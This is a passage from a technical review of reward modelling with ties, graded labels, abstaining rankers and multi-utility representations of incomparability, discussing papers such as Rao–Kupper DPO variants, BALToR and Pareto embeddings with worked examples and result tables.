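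The proposed correction for datasets without ties is applied during training. Each step treats the reward model's current gap as $\hat d$, solves the equation for $d$, and subtracts the bias term before computing the Bradley–Terry loss. Taken literally, this seems to shift the learned gap in the wrong direction. The loss is smallest when its input equals the log-odds of the forced choices. Because the correction enlarges the gap before the loss is computed, the reward model's own gap ends up smaller than it would without the correction. In the example with strengths of 4 and 1, it would settle at 1.13, further from the true 1.39 than the uncorrected 1.25.

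The experiments nevertheless favour the method, although they are small:

- In a simulation with known rewards, a network trained with Bradley–Terry misjudged gaps by more than one trained with Rao–Kupper. The difference in average error was 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10.
- Liu, Ge and Zhu applied the correction to DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, with a language model of 160 million parameters. Test accuracy was 53.3% without the correction and 55.8%, 60.4% and 59.6% at θ = 2, 5 and 10. They call the best result an improvement of more than 10%, but that is relative, and the gain is 7 percentage points.
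- With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and θ = 5, responses trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons when Llama 3 judged and 53.7% when Qwen2 did.

All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have contained as few as 240 pairs. If so, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

A last experiment used actual tie labels from the same two judge models. Among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. Liu, Ge and Zhu trained one policy with a Rao–Kupper version of DPO and another with ordinary DPO, on mixtures with different shares of ties. The Rao–Kupper policy's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. The all-ties result can't show that ties improve the reward model, which is what they conclude. It mostly shows that barely training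 a policy is better than training it on noise, because ties alone don't push the Rao–Kupper policy away from its reference model, whereas ordinary DPO learns to favour one of two similar responses on weak grounds.

Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human data with ties as their main limitation, and say that collecting it would have been expensive. Chatbot Arena's voters had already declared many ties, but these were between many different chatbots.

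### Half labels and graded labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bradley–Terry model and changes the labels. A label $z$ is 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better, 0.5 for a tie, and something in between for "slightly better". The loss is the same as in Christiano and colleagues (2017), with $z$ and $1-z$ as the weights on the two outcomes. Liu, Pan and colleagues justify it with one assumption, that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Labelling ties 0.5 and forcing a choice then lead to the same scores with unlimited data, and the 0.5 labels are less noisy when data are limited. The shrinkage that Liu, Ge and Zhu describe would remain, but on this view it isn't an error, because the gap between two scores reflects how many people would choose A.

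The assumption fails if everyone leans slightly towards A and answers "tie". The average label is then 0.5, although everyone would choose A if ties weren't allowed. To prevent this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Annotators would then have to guess other people's opinions as well as form their own.

In the first experiment, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, when trained on two-level labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with either three or five.

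The second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The loss in the table measures how far each model's probabilities were from those of the labelling model.

| Share of ties | Llama accuracy | Llama loss | Gemma accuracy | Gemma loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
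| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

As the share of ties rises, accuracy on RewardBench shows no steady trend until every pair is a tie and the model has nothing to learn from. The loss changes far more. The Gemma model trained without ties had a loss of 6.48 because it made extremely confident predictions where the labelling model was less sure, and making a quarter of the pairs ties was enough to prevent this. Ties thus did more to limit the size of the reward gaps than to improve the ranking. Limiting the gaps could matter more for training a policy than a point of accuracy, but Liu, Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rewards.

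They also argue against using Rao–Kupper for reward models because it adds a parameter to tune, it handles only three levels, and a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. The first two objections have answers. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) learns the parameter, θ, from the data along with the scoring function, by writing it as $1 + e^{a}$ and letting $a$ take any value. More levels only require more thresholds. According to *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020), Rao–Kupper and Davidson are the three-outcome cases of two standard models for graded answers, the cumulative link model and the adjacent-categories model respectively.

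*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies this approach to human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which run from −3 to 3, and learns the thresholds together with the rewards. One version makes the thresholds symmetric. Another learns each threshold separately, which could account for a habit such as favouring the first response. The 0 labels in HelpSteer3-Preference need careful interpretation because they come from annotators who disagreed mildly and had no way to answer "equal".

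### Adding ties to DPO

DPO can use either tie model, because its implicit rewards provide a score gap $d$ for any two responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry probability in the DPO loss with each of the two. The Rao–Kupper version has the losses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(d - \log\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(d - \log\theta) - \log\sigma(-d - \log\theta) - \log(\theta^2 - 1),$$

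and the Davidson version has

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-d} + \delta e^{-d/2}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{d}{2} - \log\delta.$$

A win increases $d$, while a tie moves it towards zero, which keeps the relative probability of the two responses at its value under the reference model. The researchers set θ = 3 and δ = 2 so that equally good responses tie half the time.

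At δ = 2, the Davidson model gives a win a probability of $\sigma(d/2)^2$ and a tie a probability of $2\sigma(d/2)\sigma(-d/2)$, as if the judge made two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons at half the gap and declared a tie when each response won once. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the resulting loss is the half-label loss with β halved, so the Davidson results below are also evidence about half labels.

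The tasks were translating Chinese and French into English and summarizing Reddit posts. For translation, Chen, Yang and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and about 800 of each for French. For summaries, they used an earlier DPO model to choose the ties, which made up 15% of the pairs.

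The table compares four training methods, using one value of β for each language. COMET is a second automatic metric, and the length ratio compares a translation's length with the reference translation's.

| Task | Training | KL divergence | BLEURT | COMET | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, β = 0.4 | DPO, clear pairs only | 56.0 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 1.09 |
| | DPO, ties entered as wins | 18.2 | 66.6 | 80.4 | 1.20 |
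| | Rao–Kupper | 14.8 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 1.12 |
| | Davidson | 17.0 | 67.1 | 81.0 | 1.11 |
| French, β = 1.0 | DPO, clear pairs only | 12.4 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 1.00 |
| | DPO, ties entered as wins | 11.5 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 1.00 |
| | Rao–Kupper | 11.6 | 76.3 | 85.1 | 1.50 |
| | Davidson | 10.3 | 76.6 | 86.3 | 1.03 |

In Chinese, adding ties reduced the divergence from the reference model under every loss. Treating ties as wins for the slightly better translation in ordinary DPO lowered translation quality, with a best BLEURT score of 66.6 at any β, compared with 67.1 for the tie losses. DPO on clear pairs also reached 67.1 at higher values of β, its best score without degenerate output, but with about twice the divergence of the tie losses.

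Results on summarization were similar. At a divergence of about 10, an automatic judge rated the Davidson version's summaries better than human-written ones 67.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for DPO trained on clear pairs. Each figure comes from 256 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3 points. The best win rate at any β was 71.5% for both methods.

BLEURT scores were used to choose the training pairs, so BLEURT acts as the reward here, and COMET can help show whether the policy exploited it. In Chinese at β = 0.1, DPO on clear pairs had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its COMET score fell to 70.2, from 77.9 for the untrained model. Its translations were three times as long as the references. The Rao–Kupper version at the same β scored 80.2 on COMET, and its translations were 1.22 times as long as the references.

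The French results contradict this. For β from 0.5 to 1.2, DPO on clear pairs produced translations within 2% of the reference length, while those from the Rao–Kupper version were 20% to 57% longer and had lower COMET scores. One Davidson run produced translations more than four times too long. These runs don't support the claim by Chen, Yang and colleagues that ties can regularize training without hurting performance. However, the French dataset was tiny and each setting had one random seed, so the failures and some of the successes may be due to chance.

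Their clearest finding is that DPO trained only on clear pairs still ranked held-out ties in Chinese confidently. Its reward gaps on those ties had a standard deviation of 13.2, and nearly all its preference probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Under the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3.

Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human tie labels, as do Liu, Ge and Zhu. Both papers report early results from small models, and their ties are pairs that were about equal according to an automatic score or judge.

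### Coding "cannot compare" as a tie

The pairs that people label as ties may include some that are incomparable because their merits conflict. All the losses above treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close, which an incomparable pair does not provide. In the running example, coding A against B and A+ against B as ties pulls A and A+ towards the same score. This conflicts with the judge's preference for A+ over A and understates the value the judge places on the corrected page reference.

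The error grows with the number of incomparable answers. Suppose the judge always prefers A+ to A, and a developer fits half labels with equal weight on each pair. If B is the only other answer, the fitted model predicts that A+ beats A 82% of the time. With five such answers, all coded as ties with A and A+, the prediction falls to 64%, even though the judge is just as sure about the page reference.

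A model with a tie threshold can fit these judgments if A+ scores 1, B scores 0 and A scores −1, with the threshold at 1.5 and little noise. A+ then clearly beats A, and B ties with both. But these scores make a corrected page reference worth more than any difference between bluntness and encouragement, and the model would treat every improvement smaller than 1.5 elsewhere in the data as a tie.

A threshold can no longer represent the judge's preferences when B has an improved version too. Suppose the judge prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but can't rank any blunt answer against any encouraging one. A threshold amounts to giving every answer an interval of the same width, and no intervals can reproduce these preferences, as the first section showed.

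The data are symmetric between A and B, so the best fit gives A and B one score and A+ and B+ another. The model must then make the same prediction for A+ against A as for A+ against B, although the judge always prefers A+ to A and never prefers it to B. With half labels, the model predicts that A+ wins 75% of the time in both pairs.

A separate tie parameter for each pair, as in Ameli and colleagues' rankings, would weaken the pull toward equal scores. If judges answer "tie" every time, a large enough parameter explains the answers whatever the scores are, which has nearly the same effect as leaving the pair out of the likelihood. But those rankings used about 400 votes per pair on average, while a reward model is often trained on one judgement per pair and would have to predict the parameter from the text of the two responses. It is easier to find out what the annotator meant and to reserve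 the tie label for equally good answers.

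## Predicting partial orders by abstaining on uncertain pairs

A ranker that abstains makes no prediction for the pairs where its evidence is weakest, whereas a model with a tie parameter still predicts every pair. The abstaining ranker's remaining predictions should form a partial order. Researchers developed abstention mainly for label ranking, where a model orders a fixed set of labels for each new case. In one standard dataset, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the model predicts each person's ranking from 11 facts about them. In reward modelling, the prompt corresponds to the person and the responses to the sushi, except that the responses change with every prompt.

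### Keeping the pairs that an ensemble agrees on

Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues published the first method of this kind in *Predicting Partial Orders* (2010). It can turn any ranker into one that abstains:

1. Draw $k$ random resamples of the training data and train one ranker on each.
2. For each pair, let $P(a,b)$ be the share of the $k$ rankers that place $a$ above $b$.
3. Keep "$a$ above $b$" if $P(a,b)$ is at least a threshold α.
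4. Wherever the result has $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, add $a$ above $c$.

The last step can't repair a cycle. Suppose three rankers return the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of them place a above b, two place b above c, and two place c above a, so any threshold up to 2/3 keeps all three preferences, which form a cycle. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the lowest threshold that produces no cycle. Here that threshold is 1, and the method abstains on all three pairs because none has unanimous support. For $n$ items the search takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, which is negligible for a GRPO group of 64 responses.

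Adding the missing rankings can restore a pair that the threshold removed. Suppose three of five rankers return abc, one returns bca and one returns cab. The support is then 80% for a above b, 80% for b above c and 60% for a above c. A careful developer might raise the threshold to 0.8. Step 3 then drops a above c, but step 4 puts it back because it follows from the other two. The result is a total order that includes the pair on which the rankers disagreed most.

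### Thresholding one distribution over rankings

In *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) looked for a way to rule out cycles from the start. Their model predicts a probability distribution over complete rankings. They add up the probabilities of all rankings with $a$ above $b$ to get $P(a,b)$, and keep the pair if $P(a,b)$ exceeds a threshold $q$ of at least 1/2.

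Thresholding the pairwise probabilities from a distribution over rankings doesn't always produce a partial order. An even mixture of the rankings abc, bca and cab gives a probability of 2/3 to each of three preferences: a over b, b over c, and c over a. Any threshold below 2/3 keeps all three, which form a cycle, and any higher threshold keeps no preferences at all.

The Plackett–Luce model doesn't have this problem. If a, b and c have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a beats b with probability 4/6 ≈ 0.67, b beats c with probability 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and a beats c with probability 4/5 = 0.80. At $q = 0.7$, only the ranking of a above c remains, and b is unranked against both. At $q = 0.6$, all three pairwise rankings remain.

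The kept pairs are always transitive because the odds multiply:

$$\frac{v_a}{v_c} = \frac{v_a}{v_b}\cdot\frac{v_b}{v_c}.$$

A pair passes the threshold when its odds exceed $q/(1-q)$, which is at least 1, so if a over b and b over c both pass, the product of their odds passes too. More generally, thresholding produces a partial order for every $q$ exactly when the probabilities satisfy partial stochastic transitivity, which requires $P(a,c)$ to be at least as large as the smaller of $P(a,b)$ and $P(b,c)$ whenever both are above 1/2. The cyclic mixture violates this condition because its $P(a,c)$ is only 1/3.

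Plackett–Luce rules out cycles by assumption. When fitted to the cyclic mixture, it gives all three items the same weight and abstains on every pair, so its output does not show the cycle.

The assumption also limits which partial orders the method can produce. Cheng and colleagues prove that with $M$ items it can produce $\frac{1}{M+1}\binom{2M}{M}$ shapes, all of them semiorders, which are interval orders in which every interval has the same width. With four items, it can produce 14 of the 16 shapes a partial order can have. They prove a similar guarantee for the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability falls with its distance from a central ranking, but the usual form of that model produces only $M$ shapes.

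A Bradley–Terry reward model can use the same rule, since a probability above 0.7 means a score gap of more than 0.85. In the first section's example, only the preference for A+ over A had a fitted probability above 0.7. The ranker keeps A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both, which matches what the judges think even though the fitted probabilities are wrong. The rule still fails once B also has an improved version, B+. The correct order then ranks A+ above A and B+ above B and leaves every other pair unranked, but the rule can only produce semiorders, and this is one of the two shapes that no semiorder has.

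### Correctness and completeness

Any ranker can avoid errors by abstaining on everything, so the 2010 paper evaluates predictions with two numbers. With $C$ for the number of pairs ranked correctly, $D$ for the number ranked wrongly and $N$ for the number of pairs that the true order ranks,

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{C+D}{N}.$$

Suppose the true order is a, b, c, d, which ranks six pairs. A ranker places a above the other three and d above c, and abstains on the pairs (b, c) and (b, d). It ranks three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so its correctness is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and its completeness is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. If it also abstained on (c, d), its correctness would rise to 1 and its completeness would fall to 0.5.

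Cheng and colleagues tested ensembles of ten rankers on 16 datasets that required ranking positive examples above negative ones, and on eight label-ranking datasets. The table shows three datasets of each kind.

| Dataset | Task | Correctness without abstention | Correctness with abstention | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Positives above negatives | 0.575 | 0.684 | 0.575 |
| Horse colic | Positives above negatives | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.790 |
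| Mushroom | Positives above negatives | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Authorship | Label ranking | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.989 |
| Glass | Label ranking | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.990 |
| Vowel | Label ranking | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.988 |

Average correctness never fell, but the share of pairs on which the ranker abstained varied widely. On the sonar data, it abstained on 42% of the pairs, and the share of wrong rankings dropped from 21% to 16%. On the mushroom data, it abstained on 19% of the pairs without improving correctness, since it already ranked them all correctly.

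Abstention alone can't explain some of the gains. On the authorship data, leaving out 1.1% of the pairs could raise average correctness by at most 0.022, even if every omitted pair had been ranked wrongly, but the reported gain is 0.031. The rest probably comes from combining ten rankers, which often improves predictions even without abstention. The label-ranking data were also artificial, because a simple classifier had generated the "true" rankings from its own class probabilities.

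On the sushi data, which contains rankings made by people, the 2010 method couldn't exceed a completeness of about 0.4 because lower thresholds produced cycles. The 2012 method covered the full range up to complete rankings and was somewhat more correct at the same completeness. Plackett–Luce did particularly well, though its lead over the Mallows model was small.

### Choosing how many pairs to leave open

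A developer still has to pick the threshold, and one way is to set a penalty for abstaining. In *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2020) study models that attach several yes-or-no labels to an item. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and $c$ for an abstention, the best policy is to predict a label only when its chance of being wrong is at most $c$. For pairs, if the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error, the model should rank a pair only when the predicted order has at least a 75% probability of being right.

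*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) also uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, but its ranker abstains when two inputs are close together. That rule would work badly for the short-story feedback, because A and A+ are nearly identical yet are the easiest pair in the example to compare.

Few developers know what an abstention costs relative to an error, but they may know how many pairs their experts have time to check. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, start from this limit. They take a trained ranker as given and look for a selection function $g$, which is 1 when the ranker should answer and 0 when it should abstain. With $\ell$ for the loss on a pair, the problem is

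$$\min_g \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \, g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g] \ge c.$$

The objective is the ranker's average loss on the pairs it answers, and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is the coverage, the share of pairs it answers. At $c = 0.7$, the ranker may abstain on at most 30% of pairs.

A pair's conditional risk is the expected loss if the ranker answers. The optimal rule is to answer when this risk is below a cutoff β and abstain when it is above, with β set so that coverage equals $c$. If many pairs have a risk of exactly β, the ranker chooses at random which of them to answer. If a rule answered a riskier pair and abstained on a safer one, swapping the two would lower the average loss without changing coverage. When the loss counts errors and the ranker always predicts the most likely outcome, the risk is one minus that outcome's probability.

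The true risk is unknown, so the algorithm, BALToR, plugs in an estimate:

1. Turn the ranker's scores into probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss, using either the Rao–Kupper model or a similar model with normally distributed noise.
2. Estimate the risk of each pair in a calibration set, which needs no labels.
3. Set the cutoff at the value that a share $c$ of those estimates falls below.
4. Answer a new pair if its estimated risk is below the cutoff.

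In this setting the ranker can predict a tie, so an answer of "equal" counts towards coverage. The Rao–Kupper parameter θ is $2n/n' - 1$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $n'$ the number without ties. With this value, the model gives two items with equal scores a tie probability that matches the fraction of tied pairs in the dataset. It gives pairs with unequal scores a lower tie probability, so it predicts too few ties on average.

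The researchers tested BALToR on four collections of search results in which human assessors had graded each document's relevance. Two documents with the same grade count as a tie.

| Dataset | Size | Relevance grades | Ties among answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-30k | Over 30,000 queries, about 125 documents each | 5 | 46% |
| Yahoo | About 19,500 queries and 473,000 pages | 5 | 45% |
| MQ2007 | 1,700 queries | 3 | 72% |
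| OHSUMED | 106 queries, 16,140 query–document pairs | 3 | 59% |

The experiments used seven coverage targets from 99% down to 70%. Actual coverage stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the target on three datasets and 0.2 points on OHSUMED. As coverage fell, accuracy on the answered pairs rose whether the risk estimate was one minus the highest probability or was based on the margin between the two highest. Abstaining at random left accuracy flat. The mix of wins, ties and losses hardly changed (on MQ2007 the share of ties stayed between 71.8% and 72.5%), so the gains didn't come from dropping one kind of outcome.

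With the Rao–Kupper probabilities, the margin did best on all four datasets, while entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, did worse than abstaining at random. Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of those probabilities. A calculation at θ = 6.1, roughly the value for a dataset with 72% ties, shows how this can happen.

| Score gap | Most likely outcome | Chance that this is wrong | Entropy |
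|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tie | 28% | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | Tie | 35% | 0.81 |
| 1.8 | Win | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | Win | 23% | 0.58 |

Entropy is highest at a gap of 0.9, so an entropy rule would abstain there before abstaining at 1.8, where the ranker is wrong half the time. The calculation also shows that uncertain pairs needn't have close scores. When ties are common, equal scores are good evidence of a tie, and the riskiest pairs are on the border between a tie and a win.

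Even a low abstention rate can leave an expert with many pairs to judge. A query with 125 documents has 7,750 pairs, so at 99% coverage the expert would still have to judge about 78 of them. Ferrara and colleagues assume that the expert judges these pairs correctly, which they acknowledge is open to challenge.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results for a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. When the model abstained on the most uncertain 30% of its decisions, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.56 to 7.31 percentage points across the tests in the RMB benchmark, and by an average of 2.81 points on five sets of questions from the PPE Correctness benchmark. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead counts a preference as confident only when the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap.

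### Partial label ranking predicts ties

Partial label ranking is a different task, despite its similar name. It predicts a weak order, which *MORE-PLR* (2026) and other work in the field call a bucket order. Items in the same bucket are tied, and the buckets are fully ranked. The standard method codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then looks for the bucket order with the smallest total distance from the pair probabilities. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it.

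Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, problem, compare this with simpler rules. One of them, a version of the Copeland method, gives an item one point for each clear win and half a point for each near-even pair, then ranks the items by their totals. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 lead to three different answers:

| Rule | Result |
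|---|---|
| Keep pairs above 0.7 and abstain on the rest | a above c, b unranked |
| Closest bucket order | a, b and c all tied |
| Copeland, with 0.3 to 0.7 counted as near-even | a above b above c |

For the closest bucket order, 0.67 is nearer to a tie and 0.80 is nearer to a win. A bucket order can't tie b with both a and c while ranking a above c, so the closest one drops that ranking, which has the most support. Copeland scores are 1.5 for a, 1 for b and 0.5 for c, which ranks a above b and b above c even though both pairs count as near-even in the scoring.

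Wang, Alfaro and Bengs used 17 datasets, 15 of them derived from classification problems. With complete training rankings, the standard method had the best average rank. With 60% of the label positions missing, another simple rule, Borda, which ranks items by their average chance of winning, came first. They found no significant difference between Borda and the standard method at any level of missing data, although they write that such rules consistently outperform the standard method on incomplete data. They had also tuned the simple rules' tie settings on the 15 derived datasets. On the two real datasets, Borda scored higher than the standard method for algae and lower for films.

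### Abstaining on everything hard

A limit on the average abstention rate prevents a ranker from abstaining on every pair, but the ranker can still abstain on nearly all pairs from the hardest prompts and meet the limit by answering pairs from easy ones. Its accuracy on the answered pairs then looks good because those pairs are easy.

Nguyen and Hüllermeier prove a related result for ranking labels by relevance. If each label's relevance is independent of the others', the best partial ranking of a given size keeps the labels at the top and bottom and leaves out those in the middle. In policy training, such a ranker would still distinguish excellent responses from terrible ones, but as the policy improves and its responses become more alike, the ranker would leave out more of the comparisons the policy needs.

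A fixed limit on abstention can also force a ranker to order pairs it can't rank reliably. If a reward model is unreliable on half of all pairs, it must still rank some of them to meet a 70% coverage target. The cutoff comes from a calibration set, so coverage can drift when a trained policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the set.

### Miscalibrated probabilities

A fixed threshold such as 0.9 works well only if the model's probabilities are reliable. Ordinary DPO produced wide reward gaps on Chen, Yang and colleagues' held-out Chinese ties. If those gaps were normally distributed around zero, a threshold of 0.9 would still rank about 87% of the ties. Under the same assumption, it would rank about 9% with the Rao–Kupper version, which produced narrower gaps. Abstention therefore works best on a model whose training has limited its reward gaps.

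Setting the cutoff by coverage, as BALToR does, is less sensitive to overconfidence because only the order of the risk estimates matters. A model that is equally overconfident everywhere still abstains on the right pairs. Uneven overconfidence is more dangerous. For example, a reward model that is overconfident about long responses would keep those comparisons and abstain on others that it predicts more accurately, and the policy could still exploit length.

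BALToR also covers only what Ferrara and colleagues call ambiguity rejection, which means abstaining close to the boundary between outcomes. They leave novelty rejection, which means abstaining on inputs unlike the training data, for future work. Reward overoptimization probably depends more on novelty, because training moves a policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

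### Reading the model's ignorance as a fact about the judge

Researchers use "incomparable" in several senses that have little to do with a judge finding neither answer better. Both papers by Cheng and colleagues call a pair incomparable when the ranker abstains on it. In *Preference rules for label ranking* (2019), the word means that the data contain no preference between two labels. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs describe the items in a bucket as tied or incomparable, without distinguishing ties from incomparability. A developer who reads such output literally could report that people can't choose between two answers when nobody was asked to compare them.

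Cheng and colleagues' two methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 judges compare A with B and 550 choose A. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to these votes gives A a probability of 0.55 and abstains at any higher threshold, even if many more votes arrive in the same proportion. In an ensemble of rankers trained on resamples of the votes, almost all would rank A above B, because A keeps its majority in about 99.9% of resamples. The first method abstains when the judges are divided, whereas the ensemble abstains when the data don't clearly show which answer has the majority. The rankers all learn from the same data, so they can agree on a pair that nobody has compared, and the ensemble then fails to abstain.

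*A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) instead learns the threshold from judges who were allowed to abstain. It fits the scores and the threshold together, using comparisons that include the judges' abstentions. The model's abstentions therefore reflect when judges declined to choose, but don't indicate the judges' reasons.

In their 2010 paper, Cheng and colleagues assume that a complete true order usually exists and treat the prediction as an incomplete estimate of it. They note that if the true order is itself partial, a ranker should also have to predict which pairs are incomparable, which would call for different learning algorithms. Correctness and completeness don't test for this, because a ranker that placed A above B for a judge who finds them incomparable would lose nothing on either measure.

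Collecting more labels on the abstained pairs is a practical way to find out why the model was uncertain. If the estimated probability moves well away from one half, the model had lacked data. If it stays near one half after many judgements, the judges are divided or undecided.

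## Representing incomparability with several utility functions

Two scores per answer, as in the first section, can represent incomparability where a single score can't. The general method gives each response several utilities and ranks one response above another only if no utility disagrees. If $U$ is the set of utilities, then

$$x \text{ is at least as good as } y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

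When all the utilities are equal, $x$ and $y$ are tied. When some favour $x$ and others favour $y$, the two are incomparable.

The table adds two answers, C and D, to the short-story example.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| A, blunt and thorough | 3 | 1 |
| A+, A with a corrected page reference | 3.2 | 1 |
| B, encouraging but covering less | 1 | 3 |
| C, mediocre on both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
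| D, fairly good on both | 2.5 | 2.5 |

D dominates C because it is better on both criteria. D and A are incomparable because D is more encouraging but A is more thorough.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, work out when a preference over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) has such a representation, with the expected utility of the lottery in place of $u(x)$. They keep two standard axioms. Independence requires a ranking of two lotteries to hold when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and continuity requires rankings to hold in the limit. They prove that a transitive preference satisfies both axioms exactly when a set of continuous utilities represents it. The proof assumes that the set of outcomes is compact, as every finite set is.

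A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so policies can be compared by their expected utilities. One policy can dominate another in this comparison even when none of its responses dominates any of the other's. For example, neither A nor B dominates C, but a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has an expected score of 2 on both criteria, so it dominates a policy that always gives C.

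Dubra and colleagues also show that a single utility can always agree with every ranking in such a preference. In this example, the sum of the two scores is one such utility. It gives A+ 4.2 and A and B 4 each, so it also ranks A+ above B, which the original preference does not. The highest-scoring option under such a utility is always undominated, so a developer who only wants one good answer per prompt may lose little by using a single score, provided that it is accurate. The added rankings matter more in policy training, where every difference in score has an effect.

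### Criteria, people or weightings

The utilities in the set can stand for different things.

| Each utility is | An unranked pair means that | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion, such as thoroughness | Each response is better in some way | A decision about how much each criterion matters |
| One person's preferences | People disagree | A vote, a compromise or a different answer for each person |
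| One admissible weighting of the criteria | The ranking depends on the weights | Narrower limits on the weights |

When each utility function represents a person, the rule leaves a pair unranked if even one person disagrees with the rest. For example, A and B stay unranked if 999 people prefer A and one prefers B. This may suit a small committee, but the rule would rank few pairs if it were applied to the 6,400 annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference.

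A developer using weightings might decide that thoroughness should get 40% to 60% of the weight. A scores 1.8 at one limit and 2.2 at the other, while B scores 2.2 and 1.8, so they remain incomparable. Only the two limits need checking. Dubra and colleagues prove that the ranking never changes when the set gains a weighted sum of its existing utilities with no negative weights. For the same reason, the two criteria alone rank policies the same way as the set of all their possible weightings. It is therefore impossible to tell from preferences which reading of the set is correct.

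### Learning from chosen subsets

To learn several utilities, researchers can show a judge a set of items and ask for every item that no other item in the set beats, which may be one item or several. If the judge rejects an item, at least one other item is better, but the judge needn't say which. A choice function represents these choices as a rule that assigns a chosen subset to every set of options.

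If the judge chooses both A and B, economists have traditionally concluded that the two are equally good. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) instead treats them as incomparable and assumes that no two different items are ever equal. Its model therefore treats a real tie as incomparability, while a tie model makes the opposite mistake when annotators use "tie" for conflicting merits. The paper also counts lack of knowledge as a source of incomparability. For example, a laptop buyer may not know whether they will run simulations or do office work. The model represents this uncertainty with the same utilities it would use for a conflict between speed and weight, although here more information could settle the choice.

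The utilities also depend on the rule assumed to connect them to choices. Under Pareto dominance, a judge offered A, B and D would choose all three. Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on AI safety, describe another rule, which selects only the items that are best on at least one utility. This rule would reject D, even though D has the highest total. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls choices that fit this kind of rule "pseudo-rationalisable" and notes that they don't have to be as consistent as choices that fit the Pareto rule.

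### Pareto embeddings

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a neural network to give each item several utilities, so that the undominated items in each set match the chosen ones. Their loss has two main terms:

- A chosen item must lead every other item in the set by at least 1 on at least one utility.
- For each rejected item, some other item must lead it by at least 1 on every utility.

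A third term keeps items with similar features close together, and a fourth keeps the utilities from growing large.

The second requirement is stricter than Pareto dominance, which needs a lead on only one criterion. If a judge rejects A in favour of A+, the loss pushes A+ ahead on both utilities, even though correcting the page reference did not make the answer more encouraging. The learned utilities can therefore reproduce the judge's choices without matching any criterion the judge would recognize.

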